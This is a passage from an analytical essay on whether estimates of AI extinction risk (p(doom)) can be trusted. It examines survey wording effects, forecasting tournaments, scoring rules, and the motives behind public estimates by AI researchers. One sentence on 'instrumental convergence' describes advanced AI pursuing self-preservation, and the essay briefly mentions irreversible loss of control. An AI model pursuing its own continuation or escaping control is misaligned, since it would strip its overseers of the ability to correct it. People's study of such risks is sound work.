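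It is also unclear which outcomes worried the respondents. Grace concedes that the answers don't separate literal extinction from permanent disempowerment, and that some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster. She thinks the many headlines that shorten the result to a "risk of extinction" can be misleading.

### Dates that move by decades

Wording can change forecasts of timing by decades. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to outdo human workers at every *task*, and others when they could do so in every *occupation*. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Since a job consists of tasks, the two dates should be close together, but they were 69 years apart. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

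The team can't explain why the questions about occupations and tasks got different answers. Before answering, the people asked about occupations had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have reminded them how hard some work is to automate. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

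The form of the answer mattered too. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of such machines to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of such machines within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years and the second group's within 34, although both questions concerned the same event. Grace and her co-authors themselves conclude that if unimportant changes in a question move the answers a lot, even an average over many people is a poor guide to the truth.

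The risk estimates look steady compared with these shifts, but the survey did not test them in the same way, since all four questions on disaster asked for a percentage.

### One in 30 million

The XPT's organisers changed the question format in a survey of college graduates that they ran alongside the tournament. The graduates' median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the organisers showed people from the same sample some examples of probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which is one 600,000th of the earlier figure.

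One explanation is that percentages inflate small risks, because people who mean "very unlikely" pick something like 2 on a scale from 0 to 100. Another is that the examples lowered the answers, since they included the 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn becomes US president, and the new medians were close to that. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't separate the two effects, and it gives no reason to trust the lower figure over the higher one.

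The percentage scale may also explain AI researchers' 5%. A commenter under Grace's post suspected that many of them write 5% to mean a small chance they can't quantify. Grace gives several reasons to doubt this in AI Impacts' FAQ. Somebody whose real guess is 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which would be strange ways to express a tiny chance. As far as she knows, only one experiment has shown the effect. She also argues that if the effect were common and lasting, people who think about AI risk for longer should come across other rare events and lower their estimates, but the respondents who had thought about it most gave similar or somewhat higher ones.

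The first two reasons make it unlikely that most researchers who write 5% privately believe in one in a million. The last is weaker, since people may think about the subject more because they are already worried. Researchers are also more used to numbers than the average graduate, which should shrink the effect, but even a much smaller effect would matter. If asking for odds lowered their answers by a factor of only 100, the median would be 0.05%. Giving half of the next survey's respondents the odds format would be an easy way to settle this.

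### What other surveys asked

Other surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict Grace's, mostly because they asked a different question. In 2025, O'Donovan and others at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about the one thing that worried them most. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers "our survey suggests not". But a person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about something nearly certain. Grace's respondents did much the same when asked how much concern various scenarios deserve. The spread of false information drew "substantial" or "extreme" concern from 86% of them, and a powerful AI with badly set goals wasn't in the top five.

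According to Grace, the London survey also had a response rate of 4%, so the worst-case range for any of its results is 96 percentage points wide. She adds that the team wasn't transparent about how it chose whom to invite, and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. Grace is judging a rival survey, but a lower response rate does leave more room for bias.

Another survey tested AI experts' knowledge of safety research. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different aims will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such concepts, which casts some doubt on the idea that worried people are uninformed. Knowing the arguments may persuade people, or those who find the arguments silly may not read them.

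The definition of a catastrophe matters as much as the choice of respondents. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which a panel of experts gives estimates over several rounds and sees the group's answers in between. The 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. The median estimate from AI experts in the XPT was only 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030, but the XPT defined catastrophe as the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. The Delphi panel's examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

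Questions about policy are even harder to compare with a p(doom). In the survey that Sandle described in November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, Grace's team asked what pace of progress would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower pace while 39% chose a faster one. One question was about support for a policy and the other about optimism, and different people answered them, so the gap of 15 points or more can't show how much researchers' views changed. They may well have grown more cautious over those three years.

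The audience at a public event at Harvard is a clear case of self-selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted its first question from one in Grace's survey, to which AI researchers had given a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Before the event began, the audience's median answer fell in the range from 40% to 60%, and the mean was 50.5%. People who attend an event about a danger are presumably more worried about it than most, and the paper lists this among the likely reasons for the gap. It also lists several differences in the survey itself. The Harvard question specified "unimpeded" AI development, offered ranges to tick instead of a blank to fill in, and was asked more than two years later, after AI had advanced considerably.

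## Whether forecasting records or conduct support the numbers

Even a flawless survey would show only what AI researchers say. Someone who doubts a researcher's estimate can check how often the researcher's past forecasts were right, or what the researcher has given up because of the estimate. Without either kind of evidence, the estimate rests only on the researcher's word, though it is sometimes still worth considering.

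### When cheap talk informs

The economist Farrell (1987) showed in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* that cheap talk, or "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication," can help companies partly coordinate their entry into a market. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, show that it can also carry real information about the speaker. In their example, a company called Rayco has a demanding job and an easy one, and only Sally knows how able she is. If the wrong job would make her miserable, she will tell the truth, and Rayco can believe her even though lying itself carries no penalty. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim to be able, and Rayco learns nothing.

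Most speakers' interests differ somewhat from their listeners'. In Crawford and Sobel's model (*Strategic Information Transmission*, 1982), such a speaker can still convey rough information, which gets rougher as their interests diverge. Suppose a minister knows that a safety researcher tends to exaggerate a little. If the researcher says 10%, the minister can conclude that he is worried but can't rule out that he believes 6%. On this view, a p(doom) can be credible as "high" or "low" even if the exact figure means little.

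### Telling an exact forecaster from a cautious one

A good forecasting record would make an estimate more credible, whatever the forecaster's motives. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record can do this for very unlikely events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always gives the true probability of an event. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. They ask how many forecasts it would take to notice that F is better.

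The answer depends on the scoring rule, a formula that grades forecasts once the outcomes are known. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so 50% scores −0.69 and 99% scores −0.01. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that F and G answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. They calculate that F would need on the order of a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome. They conclude that systematic overestimation of tail risks (very unlikely events with very large consequences) is "empirically undetectable".

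Most of this difficulty arises because F and G answer separate sets of questions, so a small difference in their scores may only mean that one set was easier. When they answer the same questions, they give identical answers to all those with a true probability of 1% or more, so luck on those questions cancels out.

If F leads by *d* points per question on average, and the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of *s*, then F has a 95% chance of being ahead after about (1.645 × *s*/*d*)² questions. For the logarithmic score this gives the following figures.

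| Questions | F's average lead (*d*) | Standard deviation (*s*) | Number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sets | 0.000025 | 0.7 | About 2 billion |
| The same for both | 0.000025 | 0.005 | About 110,000 |
| The same for both, all with true probabilities below 1% | 0.0025 | 0.05 | About 1,100 |

The first figure is higher than Narayanan and Kapoor's because they dropped constant factors to get an order of magnitude. The other two are rough, since they depend on only about five unlikely events happening. Still, answering 1,100 questions at ten minutes each would take about 180 hours, which is a lot of work but feasible.

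Gross overestimation would show up even sooner. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly, none will happen. If 1% had been right, there would have been only about a 5% chance of that, so the forecaster would already look suspect.

The harder problem is that skill at judging rare events such as bank failures or volcanic eruptions might be irrelevant to judging the risk of extinction from AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the same doubt about forecasts of human-level AI, none of which has resolved. People who do well on short-term, precise questions about AI benchmarks may do badly on long-term, vague ones.

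A precise forecasting question can also fail to measure what people care about. When Narayanan and Kapoor were writing in 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The two agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams, which they thought revealed little about whether AI could replace workers.

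### Why scoring can favour higher estimates

The logarithmic score penalizes underestimates of rare events much more than overestimates. A forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens gets a score of minus infinity, which no later forecasts can offset. Calling a 1% risk one in a million lowers the score by about 0.08 points on average, eight times as much as calling a one-in-a-million risk 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of the plausible range.

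The score rewards forecasters for reporting the average of their range of estimates. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10%, 0.1% or 0.001%, the best figure to report is the mean, 3.4%, even though the middle value is only 0.1%. Someone with those beliefs should also use 3.4% when deciding how much to pay for insurance, so the score doesn't distort the estimate. But the reported figure comes almost entirely from the most pessimistic guess. If the forecaster lowered that guess from 10% to 5%, the reported figure would fall by about half.

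It is doubtful how much any of this influences a forecast of extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the penalty.

### Scoring forecasters on each other

The XPT's organisers got around this by rewarding participants for predicting one another's forecasts. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that if all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to converge on. There is some evidence that this works. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned some forecasters to this method and others to ordinary scoring on outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group.

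On those questions, more effort could bring a forecaster closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this holds for extinction from AI, where there is little evidence to find. They also note that forecasters must have no easier way to guess one another's answers than looking for the truth. Now that the XPT's medians are public, a participant in a future tournament could start from 3% or 0.38% and adjust a little. The answers might then agree more closely even if no one had learned anything about the risk.

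Experts who are good at predicting their colleagues' answers also don't seem to favor any particular view. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts on whether computers could have experiences of their own, asked participants to predict the group's answers to two questions. Their accuracy was largely unrelated to their own beliefs about digital minds and, according to the paper, may reveal little about whose beliefs are correct.

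Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who invented the method, acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that feedback on existential risk is slow and that good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

### The first 38 answers

By 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, so the organisers could compare those forecasts with events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to the AI progress that occurred.

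| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

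Both the experts and the superforecasters in the XPT expected slower AI progress than happened, and the superforecasters were further off. This strengthens the case for a high p(doom), since the superforecasters may have given low estimates partly because they doubted that powerful AI would arrive soon. It also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who trusts the XPT should prefer the superforecasters' figures to the experts'.

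But how fast AI progresses is a separate question from how dangerous it is. Even when participants assumed that transformative AI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters gave extinction a much lower probability than the experts did. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about what such AI would do. The four outcomes are also closely related, so they provide much less evidence than four independent tests would.

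Both groups expected too much progress in green technology, and here the domain experts were further off. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilo in 2024. The superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Perhaps experts tend to expect rapid change in the technologies they study, and that expectation happened to be right for AI.

Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance, so neither side can claim better judgement. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This gives critics of expert forecasting some support, but an algorithm that always predicts no change is useless for catastrophes because it will be right every year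 until one happens.

The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that a track record can't show whose p(doom) to trust. It also means the results don't support a sceptic's argument that the best forecasters are the least worried about AI. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters put the chance of that at 1% and the experts at 9%.

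### Motives for a high number

If forecasting records can't show whom to believe, motives matter more. Farrell and Rabin suggest that a sensible listener starts from the ordinary meaning of the words and then asks, "Why would she want me to think that?" Critics of p(doom) have offered several answers.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that a high p(doom) signals commitment to the cause. They also think that the field selects for people who believe in AI's power. Many researchers chose the subject because they expected it to change the world, and their colleagues keep reinforcing that belief. Anyone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably conclude that it might end very badly. They see a similar pattern among forecasters, whose community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about existential risk.

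Selection probably raises researchers' estimates of how powerful AI will become. Its effect on their estimates of danger is less clear, because someone convinced that AI will kill everybody has a good reason not to build it. Companies may also lose their most frightened employees, which would make their staff less worried on average.

Shendruk writes that when industry insiders warn of extinction, it is "a safe bet" that somebody benefits from the hype. She argues that such warnings distract people from the harms AI already causes, such as a scam that used deepfakes of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. Her examples of people with a public p(doom) include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, at 10% to 25%, and Elon Musk at 10% to 30%. Both sell AI, so when they warn that it may be powerful enough to end humanity, they are also making a claim about how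 good their products are.

### A resignation and a reply

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years working on model training there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were gambling with people's lives. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he said he was leaving the industry. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and, in the same post, put the risk of extinction "within the next decade" above 10%.

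Within days, some reports had the date wrong. Shendruk quotes the post accurately but then describes it as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030", although a decade from the post ends in 2036. The earlier date may come from Coxon, who had written that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Chen's (2026) headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's percentage with Coxon's date. The difference matters because a steady risk that adds up to 10% over ten years is only a little over 4% by the end of 2030. His own estimate for 2030 may be lower still, since *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said current risks are low.

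The exchange fits poorly with the theory that such figures are advertising. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one, a statement that seems more sincere than promotional. Hall writes in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that no public relations team would have approved the post.

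Some objections apply even to sincere estimates. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) argues that most people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title will take it for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such an event. Gold also agrees with the software engineer Bryan Cantrill that it is irresponsible for technologists to spread fear in this way.

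Researchers can warn of catastrophe without giving a percentage. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano, who had earlier estimated the response bias in Grace's survey, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His wording avoids false precision, but readers can't tell whether he means 2% or 30%.

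### What staying and leaving reveal

People often respond to posts like Hubinger's by saying that nobody who really believed the number would keep working for an AI company. Coxon and Hubinger are evidence against this, since they publicly agreed about the danger on the same day and only one of them left.

Suppose a safety researcher thinks the chance of extinction is 10% if she keeps her job and 10.1% if she quits. The difference is eight million expected deaths, so staying is the obvious choice, however frightened she is. Even if she thought her work lowered the risk by only a thousandth of a percentage point, it would still save 80,000 lives in expectation.

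The researcher could never find out whether she was right. Her work might make the company's models safer, or it might make them easier to sell and so speed up the race, in which case her presence could raise the risk to 10.2%. Her salary gives her a reason to believe she is making them safer. Coxon said that researchers carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Employees of every leading company can say this, but they can't all be working for the most careful one. A researcher could make this defence easier to test by saying in advance what would make her resign.

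People might also accept the risk because they expect enormous benefits. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate what a benevolent planner would do if AI offered both explosive growth and a chance of extinction. With realistic attitudes to risk, the planner would pay a great deal for safety, and might refuse to build such AI at all if some risk remained. The gamble can be worth taking only if people's well-being keeps rising with wealth without limit. Someone with that view could sincerely give a p(doom) of 10% and go on building, though few people value wealth that way.

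Coxon's resignation is better evidence of belief than a post on X, because he gave up a job and a career in the industry. It is much weaker evidence that the belief is true, since people have also sincerely given away their possessions before a prophesied end of the world that never came.

The researchers who answered Grace's survey were anonymous and had no audience to impress or product to promote, so the charges of signalling and advertising hardly apply to them. But they also faced no penalty for careless answers, and even a researcher who answers honestly may not know the chance of extinction.
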